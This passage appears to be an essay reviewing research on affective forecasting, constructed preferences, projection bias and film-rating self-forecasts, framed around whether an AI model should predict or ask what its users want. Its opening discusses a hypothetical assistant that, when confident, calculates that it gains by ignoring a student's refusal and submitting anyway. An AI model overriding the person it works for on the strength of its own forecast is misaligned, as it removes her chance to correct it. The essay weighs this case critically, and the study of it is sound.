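| Assistant's confidence that the ranking is good | Submit without asking | Ask, if she is always right | Ask, if she is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

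An assistant that is 95% confident that a ranking is good would expect to do better by ignoring a student who is right 90% of the time. If it asked her and she said no, it would still calculate a 68% chance that the ranking was good, and so would have reason to submit it. Someone who favors extrapolation could therefore accept Russell's framework and still override people, as long as they trusted the model more than the people. But if the assistant's confidence is misplaced, the student loses the chance to correct it when she most needs to.

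Mill's argument would still require the assistant to accept her refusal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI with the standards of a good assistant instead of with preferences alone, which is one way to build in such a requirement. A good human assistant doesn't sign a contract in her employer's name just because she is sure the employer would agree. An AI could follow the same rule, and it would still have a duty to ask as its predictions improved.

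### Bad answers and passing impulses

Asking is less useful if people's answers don't reliably reflect what they want. Systems that learn preferences often assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value to them). If β is zero, people choose at random, and as β rises they choose the best option more reliably. On this assumption, people err mostly when the options are about equally good, so their mistakes do little harm. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that real mistakes are often systematic. For example, people respond to how a question is framed and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. Without further assumptions, we can't tell from behavior whether someone is pursuing what she wants or consistently acting against it. A machine that asks people what they want therefore still needs a theory of how their answers relate to their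 wants.

An answer can also be sincere but short-lived. After a humiliating night shift, the student might tell her assistant to withdraw her from every surgical program. She is a competent adult, and she means it. A system that simply deferred to her would end a career she has wanted for years, but one that predicted what she would want the next morning might save it.

Supporters of asking can reply that these are reasons to ask better. Hendren's job-loss data show that people's answers can be informative even when the percentages they give are far too high, and a system could learn to correct for the overestimates. It could also ask the student again after she has slept, or tell her how often people regret such decisions. Mill would let the assistant argue with her at any length. Making her wait is harder to justify, because even a short delay constrains her if she can't refuse it. The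 delay is easier to justify if she agreed beforehand to wait a night before any irreversible step, though she may then demand that the assistant drop the rule, much as Alice did with her fast food.

Making her wait a night is still a much smaller imposition than deciding for her based on a forecast. If she still wants to withdraw after she has slept and heard the warnings, on Mill's view the assistant should withdraw her, even if it predicts she will regret it.

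## The case that later preferences are made, not found

Asking the student again after a night's sleep helps most if she has a settled preference that the bad shift hid. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that people have one when facing a decision like hers. In their view, people form their preferences partly by answering questions about them, choosing, and living with the result. If so, there may be nothing definite yet for either the student or a model to predict.

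### Answers that depend on the question

*The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them and the second calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks that preferences about important, complex or unfamiliar things are often like the third umpire's pitches, in that they don't exist until people are asked for them.

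Paul Slovic's best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets. In a typical pair, the safer bet gave an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. They later named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one.

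Slovic's explanation is that the two questions lead people to think differently. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward too little, whereas when they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen reasons the finding might be irrelevant to economics, including that participants might behave differently around psychologists. They designed experiments to discredit the finding but saw the same reversals.

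Later work by Slovic and others traced most reversals to people pricing the riskier bet too high compared with their choices. As Slovic points out, this shows only that the two answers disagree, and in which direction. It doesn't show that the choices were the true preference, so it doesn't establish the objection that people do have a true preference and one of the questions distorts it.

The gap can be much wider. When researchers asked people to choose between two highway safety programs, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. If the student has to choose between two hospitals, she may go by the quality of the training. If she is asked instead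 how much extra pay would make up for weaker training, she may name a sum that implies the opposite choice.

Asking people what they want can therefore shape their preferences. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that if patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to create those preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. The same would apply to an assistant that asks the student what she wants.

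### Experiences that change the person who chose

Careful questioning might overcome some of these problems, but the philosopher L. A. Paul describes one that it can't. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she imagines that Dracula offers to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you can't understand its value until you become a vampire yourself. You may also wonder whether the bite changed what they want.

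Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and also changes what she cares about most. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. Someone who tries to decide by imagining life as a parent doesn't know what that life will be like or what she will value when she is living it. McCoy and Ullman (2019), in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing such decisions even have preferences to base them on.

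The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that decision theory suits ordinary, middle-sized decisions, much as Newtonian physics suits middle-sized objects. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. Eventually he had a child, became boring too, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit answers the question of whether he chose rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" An accurate forecast would not have settled the matter for him. If a model had predicted that he would be boring and happy, he might have taken that as a reason to stay childless.

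In these examples, a person makes a decision and the change follows. Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who change through their own effort. Her example in Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory* is someone who sets out to appreciate classical music despite having had little interest in it. He can't yet be moved by what makes the music good, because that is what he is trying to learn. Callard says such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which Schweitzer Online's description of the book calls "acknowledged defective versions of the reasons they expect to eventually grasp". They resolve the conflict between their old and new outlooks by working until they see things differently, rather than by making a decision.

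A music service would have trouble serving this listener. Based on his listening history, it would recommend more of the pop songs he has always played. He might come to prefer string quartets, but only if he keeps at it, and he may give up. Playing him quartets because a model predicts that he will love them would favor a taste he doesn't have yet over the one he is trying to outgrow, and playing him pop would do the opposite.

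### A promise to a younger self

In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman whose earlier and later wishes conflict. The nobleman, a nineteenth-century socialist, will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

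Someone who has received a promise can normally release the other person from it, but Parfit accepts exceptions. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may refuse when he begs, because addiction clouds his judgment. Alice's ban on fast food may be a similar case. The Russian, however, has thought about it with a clear mind and now wants to keep his land.

Parfit suggests that the wife may still think she is bound, because the man who could release her is gone. He compares people with nations. A nation lasts as long as its people and political system are continuous enough. When they change greatly, we can speak of successive nations, such as medieval and post-imperial England. Similarly, memories, intentions and character traits connect the stages of a person's life, more strongly in some lives than in others. After a great change, it can be natural to speak of an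 earlier and a later self.

The wife's position is difficult even if one rejects this way of talking. Mill's argument would protect the man's choices from other people, but here his own earlier wish, which she promised to honor, conflicts with his present one. Whether she keeps the promise or breaks it, she overrides one of them.

### Weighing the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew spent more than a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change his values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he proposes treating a person as a group made up of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decision using its own beliefs about the world, but it takes a weighted average of what all the selves value. With one self at each stage, the value of an option is

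V = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(future),

where each U is how highly that self values the life the option leads to, and the weights add up to 1.

His example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she has read that people who train for the police come to value conformity more, and she expects to do the same. Suppose her past and present selves value a police career at 2, and her future self, once in the job, would value it at 18. All her selves value a conservation career at 6, so that option is worth 6 however she weights them.

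| Weights (past, present, future) | Police | Conservation | Recommended career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |
| More for the present: 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 5.2 | 6 | Conservation |

The recommendation changes when the weight on her future self as a police officer passes one quarter. The weights in both rows are defensible. The first row treats every stage of her life equally, while the second gives less weight to selves who share fewer of her present memories and values, which Pettigrew thinks is often reasonable.

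He gives a strong argument against requiring equal weights. Suppose Aneri lives in an oppressive society and could either resist it or train herself to approve of it. If she would come to approve strongly enough, the numbers could be the same as those in the table, and equal weights would imply that she should learn to love the oppression. Giving less weight to selves with very different values avoids this result in many cases, but it also makes it harder for someone to choose a life that would change them for the better.

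Past preferences can also deserve weight. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who gave up time with friends for years to become a musician, then suddenly lost interest and wanted to study physics. He thinks she may reasonably give some weight to her old ambition, because the studying she did for it also got her into university. But he finds few rules for how a rational person must set such weights, and he regards those few as closer to moral rules than to rational ones.

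The same framework shows why it is a mistake to choose something just because you will be glad you did. Pettigrew imagines someone choosing between a spy thriller and a romance. She knows she will be glad she read whichever one she picks, but right now she strongly prefers the romance. Her later gladness can't be enough to justify picking the thriller. An assistant that aimed only for its user's later approval would make the same mistake in more important decisions.

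Paul has objected that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves too much like other people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. She also questions whether we can compare how strongly different selves value things. Aneri's 18 is meaningful only if her future self's values are measured on the same scale as her present 6. Pettigrew offers ways to set a common scale, but it is still unclear whether any of them succeeds.

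### What forecasts can still do

Not all preferences are like this. MovieLens members who rated a film again years later mostly gave similar ratings. Slovic reports that two teams eliminated the reversals between bets in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models preferences as changing through interaction with AI systems, but reports that abstract values such as security and benevolence are relatively persistent, and that making a choice changes people's preferences mainly when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. So a system can reasonably expect someone to keep liking her usual coffee, but it has less reason to expect her preference for a residency to last, because she chooses one only once and gets little practice.

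Other people's experience also helps with unfamiliar choices. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. You would still have good reason to look. Few people marry more than once or twice, but Ullmann-Margalit notes that marriages are common overall, and the same is true of births and residencies. Pettigrew would use records of how people's values changed after such events to estimate how yours might change.

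But reactions to parenthood are more mixed than reactions to the box. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't apply the overall figure to herself. This is a problem for anyone relying on averages, but it may favor models, which can compare her with many narrower groups. Paul objects that a person who relies on other people's verdicts isn't choosing authentically, by her own sense of what the life would be like. That may be a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

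A constructed preference can also be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the reversals before they found them, and picked pairs of bets that would produce them. Given the form of the question, a model could likewise predict the answer. Similarly, if police training reliably makes people value conformity more, a model can predict that change before Aneri applies. The claim that there is nothing to predict is therefore too strong. A model could try to predict what a person would choose, what price she would name if asked for one, and what she would value after each of the lives open to her.

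Better data could improve all of these forecasts and change which choice they favor. If research showed that Aneri would value police work at only 10, equal weights would favor conservation after all. But no amount of data about her would show how much weight her future self should get. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly say it is unclear what aligning an AI with someone means once that person's preferences change or conflict. Parfit's young Russian correctly foresaw his own change of heart. His wife knows what he wanted then and what he wants now, but she still has to decide whether to follow his earlier wishes or his current ones.

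## How badly people predict their own later feelings, tastes and values

Unlike Parfit's Russian, most people don't foresee how they will change. Psychologists have tested many people's forecasts by waiting for the event and asking them how it turned out. Most of this research is about feelings. There is less on tastes, and the evidence on values is the weakest.

### How strong a feeling will be and how long it will last

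In their review *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) divide a prediction about a future feeling into four parts: whether it will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how intense it will be, and how long it will last. They conclude that people are generally right about whether it will be good or bad, and often right about which emotion it will be. A study of sexual harassment found an exception in predicting the emotion. Women who read about a job interviewer asking harassing questions expected to be angry, but women who faced the questions in an interview mainly felt afraid.

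People are worse at predicting how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last. They tend to overestimate both, which Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert call the impact bias. In one well-known study, 33 assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted that if they were refused tenure, their happiness would average 3.4 on a seven-point scale over the next five years. Former colleagues who had been refused it within the past five years rated their happiness at 4.7. However, only seven such people replied, and they weren't the people who had made the forecasts. Those who cared least about tenure may also have been the most likely to be refused it.

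A study of student housing had a stronger design, because a lottery decided who lived where. Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert asked students how happy they would be a year after moving into a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. The students expected a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. According to Coleman's *Affective forecasting* (2022), the students had concentrated on the buildings and neglected their social life, which differed less between dormitories. When the researchers asked directly, the students said that social life mattered more.

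One of the two main explanations Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give for the impact bias is focalism, which means thinking too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. Football fans who imagine a victory forget that they will also have deadlines and a car to repair. When researchers had fans think through their other activities first, the fans' forecasts became more moderate.

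The other explanation is that people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them. In one experiment, participants failed to get a desirable job. Ten minutes later, those turned down by a single capricious interviewer were less upset than those turned down by a team, presumably because one person's opinion is easier to dismiss. Participants had not predicted this difference. Wilson and Gilbert call this oversight immune neglect because they liken the mental processes that protect people from distress to an immune system. They also report that people prefer to keep their options open, even though they are often happier with choices they can't reverse because they work harder to justify them. The medical student may therefore come to like the hospital she is matched with more than she expects, partly because she can't easily leave.

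### A dispute about the question

Some of this error may come from how researchers ask their questions. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time later. The researchers later ask how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that people who have just imagined an event, such as an election victory, take the forecasting question to be about how they will feel about that event. Their forecasts and later reports would then measure different things.

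To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students who favored either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 US presidential election to predict how they would feel if Obama won. A few days after he won, half of the students rated their general happiness and half rated their happiness about the result. McCain supporters were much happier in general than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread, and researchers conventionally call a gap of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) But McCain supporters who were asked about the result were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted. Obama supporters had overestimated their general happiness by 0.48 standard deviations and slightly underestimated their happiness about the result.

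The students' forecasts correlated at 0.89 with their later feelings about the result and at 0.30 with their later general happiness. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks because it combines both candidates' supporters, and anyone who knew which candidate a student preferred could have predicted much of the variation in feelings about the result.

In a separate group, at least three quarters of the students who got the general question said they had taken it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then tried to prevent the misunderstanding in a study of exam grades. They first asked some students how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then asked how happy they would be in general. Among students who did worse than they had expected, the extra questions reduced the average error from 1.9 points to 0.6 on a nine-point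 scale. Most of the apparent bias in this study therefore disappeared when students understood the question.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies, with 9,870 participants, and compared the error under different kinds of question.

| What researchers asked people to report | Average overestimate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
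| Feelings in general, immediately | 0.16 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that this analysis had left out many contrary studies, misclassified others, and averaged in experiments designed to make the bias disappear. By their calculations, the overestimate of feelings about an event was 0.53 after a delay and 0.50 immediately after the event. The immediate figure fell to 0.35 without the most controversial studies. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies selectively instead of stating a rule and applying it to every study. They added that the error remained largest for general feelings after a delay, even without the experiments meant to reduce it.

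Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues gave 94 people a summary of a news story in which a child dies and asked them to predict how bad the full story would make them feel. They predicted 4.9 on average, on a nine-point scale. Other people read the full story, and those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different from the forecast. Those who first answered a few questions about how well written the story was averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. People may therefore predict their immediate feelings quite well but overestimate how bad they will feel two minutes later.

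Wording doesn't explain everything. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which students competed for a hypothetical date and could then take what they believed was a mood-lifting herbal drug. Students who only imagined losing asked for a higher dose than students who had lost. People also sometimes underestimate their feelings. Aitken and colleagues (2021) found that people running a race overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would be but underestimated their pride and confidence. They made no significant error about how pleasant they would feel overall. Many recent studies combine several emotions into one positive or negative score, which could hide errors in opposite directions.

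The two sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness once some time has passed. They disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself. Which prediction matters depends on the decision. Someone buying a concert ticket mostly cares how she will feel at the concert. The medical student might be right that she will be delighted whenever she remembers getting her first choice, but she will spend most of her residency thinking about other things.

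### Wrong about the level, right about the order

Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling thought psychologists had been measuring only one kind of accuracy. They reanalyzed data from 16 studies in which a total of 1,074 people predicted a feeling and later reported it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* explains that people were wrong, on average, about how strongly they would feel, but those who expected to feel worse than others tended to be right. Gosling gives the example of a clinic whose patients are generally less upset by a positive HIV test than they had expected. The clinic could still use their forecasts to decide who most needs a counselor.

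The forecasts were not very good at ordering people by how they would later feel, either. Levine and colleagues give the average correlation between predicted and actual feelings in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis as 0.28. If the answers follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the forecasts would put two people in the right order about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People seem to be better at predicting their feelings about familiar personal events. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to name something almost certain to happen to them in four weeks' time, such as a grandson's first birthday or a dinner at a mother-in-law's house. The participants predicted how they would feel about it on a ten-point scale, and the researchers phoned within eight hours of the event to ask how they actually felt. The correlation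 between predicted and actual feelings was 0.70. With a correlation that high, predictions would correctly identify which of two people would feel better about 75% of the time. Some of that accuracy came from knowing whether the event was good or bad. On average, people felt better than they had predicted about both kinds of event, by 0.8 points for bad events and 0.3 for good ones. The result for good events is the opposite of the usual impact bias.

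The exam study shows that people's forecasts can also be accurate on average but poor at predicting who will feel happier than others. Students who got a lower grade than they expected had predicted an average happiness of 4.3 out of 9 about it, and they later rated it 4.0. Yet across all the students who made this kind of forecast, the correlation between forecast and feeling was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" could mean anything from a slightly worse grade to a failure, and they had not asked for a separate forecast for each.

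All of these correlations compare different people. The clinic needs that comparison, but someone making a decision needs to compare her own options. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* comes closer to testing this. It surveyed 209 people repeatedly over a week and another 69 over two weeks, and found that they could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, with only small errors in how good or bad they expected to feel. The dormitory study is less encouraging, because the students confidently expected one building to make them happier than another, and the building they lived in made almost no difference to their happiness.

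People who rank their options correctly can still make bad decisions if they misjudge how much they would like each one. Suppose the student expects her happiness to be 9 out of 10 at a hospital in Boston and 5 at one in her home town, but it would actually be 7 and 6. She is right that she would be happier in Boston. But if going there means living apart from her partner, she might do it for a gain of four points but not for a gain of one.

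### Tastes seen from today

People also have trouble predicting how their tastes will change. In *Predicting a Changing Taste* (1992), Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell asked people to eat the same ice cream or yogurt, or listen to the same piece of music, every day for about a week. Before they started, participants predicted how their liking would change. Some came to like the food or music more and others less, but the changes that individuals predicted had almost no correlation with the changes they experienced.

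Hunger has more predictable effects. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack to receive a week later, from a selection of healthy snacks, such as apples, and unhealthy ones, such as chocolate bars. Some workers chose at a time of day when they were likely to be hungry, and others chose just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive when workers were likely to be hungry or full. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

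| | Snack will arrive when hungry | Snack will arrive when full |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Choosing while full | 56% | 26% |

Workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one for a time of day when they would be hungry, so they took some account of their future hunger. But their hunger when choosing also affected their choice, although it had no bearing on what they would want in a week. Wilson and Gilbert give a more serious example, in which people with a heroin addiction who have just injected the drug underestimate how much they will crave it later.

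Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned this pattern into a formula. Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future tastes to resemble one's present tastes more than they will. In their model,

predicted utility = (1 − a) × true later utility + a × utility under today's tastes,

where utility is how much the person values something and a is a number from 0 to 1. If a is 0, the person predicts perfectly. If a is 1, she makes a no-change forecast. In between, she is right about the direction of the change but underestimates its size.

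Suppose a winter coat would be worth $100 to a shopper over the years she will own it, and her a is 0.4. On a freezing day, the coat feels worth $180, so she predicts a value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 180 = $132, buys it for $120, and later regrets it. On a mild day, when the coat feels worth only $40, she predicts 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = $76 and turns it down at $90, although it would have been a good purchase.

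The Amsterdam figures give an estimate of a if we assume that people whose hunger was the same at both times chose what they would really want. In that case, 78% of people want an unhealthy snack when they are hungry and 26% when they are full, a difference of 52 points. Of the full workers choosing for a hungry time, 78% should then have chosen an unhealthy snack, but only 56% did. They fell short by 22 of the 52 points, which implies an a of about 0.42. The choices hungry workers made for a full time imply about 0.31. Both estimates are rough because they treat percentages of people as if they measured how much each person wants something.

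Sales records show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), by Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang, estimated that customers who ordered cold-weather clothing were about 4% more likely to return it if the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower. A return suggests that the customer changed their mind about the purchase. Their model implied that customers underestimated changes in their own tastes by roughly a third to a half. Meghan Busse and colleagues analyzed more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that the weather on the day of purchase strongly affected whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel-drive vehicles. Projection bias would explain this, but Busse and colleagues acknowledge that sunshine making people notice convertibles would too.

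Gym memberships are weaker evidence about taste. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three US health clubs. Members on a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. They seem to have expected to go more often, but they may have overestimated their willpower rather than misjudged how much they would enjoy exercise. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015) found signs of both mistakes when they paid people to attend a gym. Participants greatly overestimated how often they would go once the payments stopped. They also failed to foresee that a month of paid visits would make going more of a habit.

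Projection bias and the impact bias often come from the same mistake, even though projection bias means expecting too little change and the impact bias means expecting too much. A professor who imagines losing her job, for example, judges the loss by what she wants today. She expects to be miserable for years because she doesn't foresee that she will come to want other things.

### Values ten years on

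In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson claimed that people make a similar mistake about who they will become. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some described how they had been ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would be in ten years. At every age, people reported more change over the past decade than others predicted for the next. In one study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band in ten years, but $80 to now see the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier.

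The results are less conclusive than they seem because Quoidbach and colleagues compared predictions with other people's memories, such as how much 30-year-olds expected to change over the next decade with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing over the last one. If the older group exaggerated how much they had changed, the younger group would look wrong even if their predictions were accurate. The researchers did check the answers about personality against longitudinal data on Americans, and found that people had changed about as much as others remembered changing. That supports their claim about personality but doesn't test their claim about values.

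Comparing the size of predicted and actual changes can also make people look mistaken when they made the best forecast they could. Suppose that in ten years, half of a group will care two points more about tradition and half will care two points less, but nobody can tell which half they are in. Each person's best forecast is "no change". Yet everyone will change by two points, so a researcher who made this comparison would conclude that they were all under an illusion. Noise in the answers adds to the apparent change. To show that people are mistaken, researchers would need to find changes that people could have foreseen but didn't.

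Longitudinal data on life satisfaction suggest that people sometimes expect too much change. *Forecasting Life Satisfaction Across Adulthood* (Lang et al., 2013) used surveys of more than 10,000 Germans who had rated their satisfaction and predicted what it would be in five years. Younger adults expected a larger improvement than they got, while older adults were too pessimistic. This shows that underestimating change isn't a general rule about how people see their futures, but it doesn't refute the claim that people underestimate how their values will change, because life satisfaction is not a value.

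### Life with an illness

Predictions about life with an illness matter because people use them to choose treatments. In many studies, healthy people expect illness to be much worse than patients say it is. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) studied patients on hemodialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They asked 49 patients and 49 healthy people about their mood many times over a week. On a scale from −2 to 2, Coleman reports, the patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. The healthy people predicted that their mood would average −0.4 on dialysis. The patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they were healthy, predicting 1.2.

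Coleman describes a similar result from Walsh and Ayton (2009), who studied people with chronic conditions such as diabetes, asthma and epilepsy. On a nine-point scale, healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 and people with a condition rated theirs at 5.9, a difference that was not significant. The healthy people had expected those with a condition to average 3.9.

These studies compare different people, but Dylan Smith and colleagues (2008) followed the same patients through a kidney transplant. The patients expected their quality of life to be about 25 points higher on a 100-point scale a year after the operation, but they later rated it about 15 points higher. Levine and colleagues put this error at 0.84 standard deviations, which is large.

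One explanation is that patients adapt to illness more fully than healthy people expect. Another is that patients use the rating scale differently. Someone who has been seriously ill may rate an ordinary day a 7 because she is comparing it with her worst days, whereas a healthy person would rate the same day a 5. If so, the healthy person's forecast of how the patient feels might be right even though it differs from the patient's own rating.

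The dialysis results give some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. If patients added a fixed amount to every rating, they would report the same gap between life on dialysis and life in good health as healthy people do. But healthy people put that gap at 1.2 points (from 0.8 down to −0.4), while patients put it at 0.5 (from 1.2 down to 0.7). These figures can't rule out that patients are also compressing all their ratings into a smaller range.

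The transplant patients' results are harder to interpret. After the operation, they remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had rated it at the time. They may have misremembered, or good health may have raised their standards, so that they would now give their old life a lower score. In that case, they gained more than 15 points by their new standards, and their forecast was more accurate than it looked. Coleman cites the philosopher Michael Plant, who argues that such changes in how people use a scale are probably not a serious problem.

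Some conditions also leave people less happy for years. Richard Lucas (2007) used two large panel surveys to follow 679 people in one country and 272 in another from before they became disabled until years afterward. Their happiness fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little, so adaptation or a change in standards does not always make up for a loss of health.

People may also be wrong about which conditions are worst. Coleman describes a study by Greene, Sturm and Evelo (2016) that found most respondents expected people to adapt better to depression than to paraplegia, although the evidence suggests the opposite. A likely reason is that someone with paraplegia can spend much of the day thinking about other things, whereas depression affects how a person feels about everything. Ranking the conditions wrongly could lead people to choose the wrong treatment or fund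 the wrong cause, even if they allowed for adaptation in general.

Patients can still mind being ill. The dialysis patients were almost as happy as healthy people but thought they would be happier if they were well. A system that used only reported mood might predict that they would gain little from a transplant, and nearly all of them might disagree.

### Which errors a model could correct

A model can correct an error that follows a pattern. If people generally overestimate how much a new job will affect their happiness after a year, the model can reduce the effect they predict. The correction would have to depend on the kind of forecast, because the same reduction would make forecasts less accurate for someone predicting how she would feel about the job itself, or for the people in Christophe and Hansenne's study, who underestimated how good they would feel.

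A model can also use the projection bias formula in reverse, to calculate the true value from a forecast. If the shopper predicts $132, the coat feels worth $180 to her today, and her a is 0.4, the true value is (132 − 0.4 × 180) / 0.6 = $100. The model might estimate some of these inputs from the weather or the time of her last meal. But the bias differs from person to person, and the calculation magnifies errors. If her stated forecast was off by $12 because she was distracted, the corrected value will be off by $20.

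Other patterns depend on the person. Tomlinson, Carmichael and colleagues (2010) asked people how happy they would be after a relationship began or ended. People who tend to worry about rejection were less happy in relationships than other people were, but they hardly allowed for this when predicting how happy a new relationship would make them. A model could correct for this if it had data on how much a person worries about rejection. But many plausible traits don't help. Christophe and Hansenne tested five, including optimism, neuroticism and emotional intelligence, along with how important the event was, how often the person had been through it, and whether it was good or bad. Together, these factors explained only 4% of the variation in people's errors, and the only significant one was whether the event was good or bad.

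Their published figures also show that a general correction would help only a little. The forecasts typically missed by about 1.6 points on the ten-point scale (the square root of the average squared error). Applying the best straight-line adjustment to everyone's forecast would reduce that to about 1.4. Some of the remaining error must be noise, such as the effect of a bad night's sleep before the grandson's birthday. The rest might be predictable from something the researchers didn't measure.

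When people's forecasts contain almost no information, as in Kahneman and Snell's experiment, correcting them doesn't help. A model would have to predict who will tire of the yogurt from other evidence, such as how people with similar tastes reacted to it. Reducing all of the student's forecasts by the same proportion would show her that less depends on the decision than she thinks, which might affect whether she is willing to leave her partner's city, but it wouldn't change her ranking of the hospitals. To improve the ranking, a model would also need information that her forecasts leave out about how the hospitals would suit her.

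## Direct comparisons between self-forecasts and models

Researchers can test whether models have that missing information by asking a person and a model to predict the same thing about the person's future. Few studies have done this, and the most thorough is about films. Others are about births, voting and help with emails, and which forecaster is more accurate varies among them.

### Guessing one's own film ratings

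From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage whether they had seen a particular film. Members who hadn't could say how many stars they expected to give it, from half a star to five, and how sure they were. Chen and colleagues compared the 551 guesses that had a usable later rating, from 277 members, with the predictions of several recommender systems. Members typically entered the rating about two months after guessing.

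In symbols, the researchers' four-part account of a rating is

y = q + μ + τ + ε,

with terms for the film's appeal (q), the member's generosity (μ), the match between the two (τ) and the noise of the occasion (ε). Suppose the average member would give a film 4 stars. One member usually rates films a quarter of a star lower than others do. She has a weakness for heist films that is worth three quarters of a star to this one, but she watches it on a bad evening, which costs it half a star. Her rating is 4 − 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 4.

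A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate q and μ closely, but it can estimate τ only as far as her earlier ratings reveal her taste for heist films. She may know about that taste even if she has never rated a heist film.

MovieLens has its own collaborative-filtering recommender, which the researchers treated as a black box. So that the results wouldn't depend on its quality, they also built three models, using up to 33 million ratings:

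- **Matrix factorization** describes every film and every member with 64 numbers learned from the ratings. It multiplies each of the film's numbers by the member's corresponding number and adds up the results to estimate how well the film suits the member. One number might happen to track how violent a film is, for example, and would raise the prediction for a member who has rated violent films highly.
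- **The item-neighborhood model** finds the 20 films most similar to the new one among those the member has rated, judging similarity by how people rated both films. If she liked those 20 more than expected, it raises its prediction.
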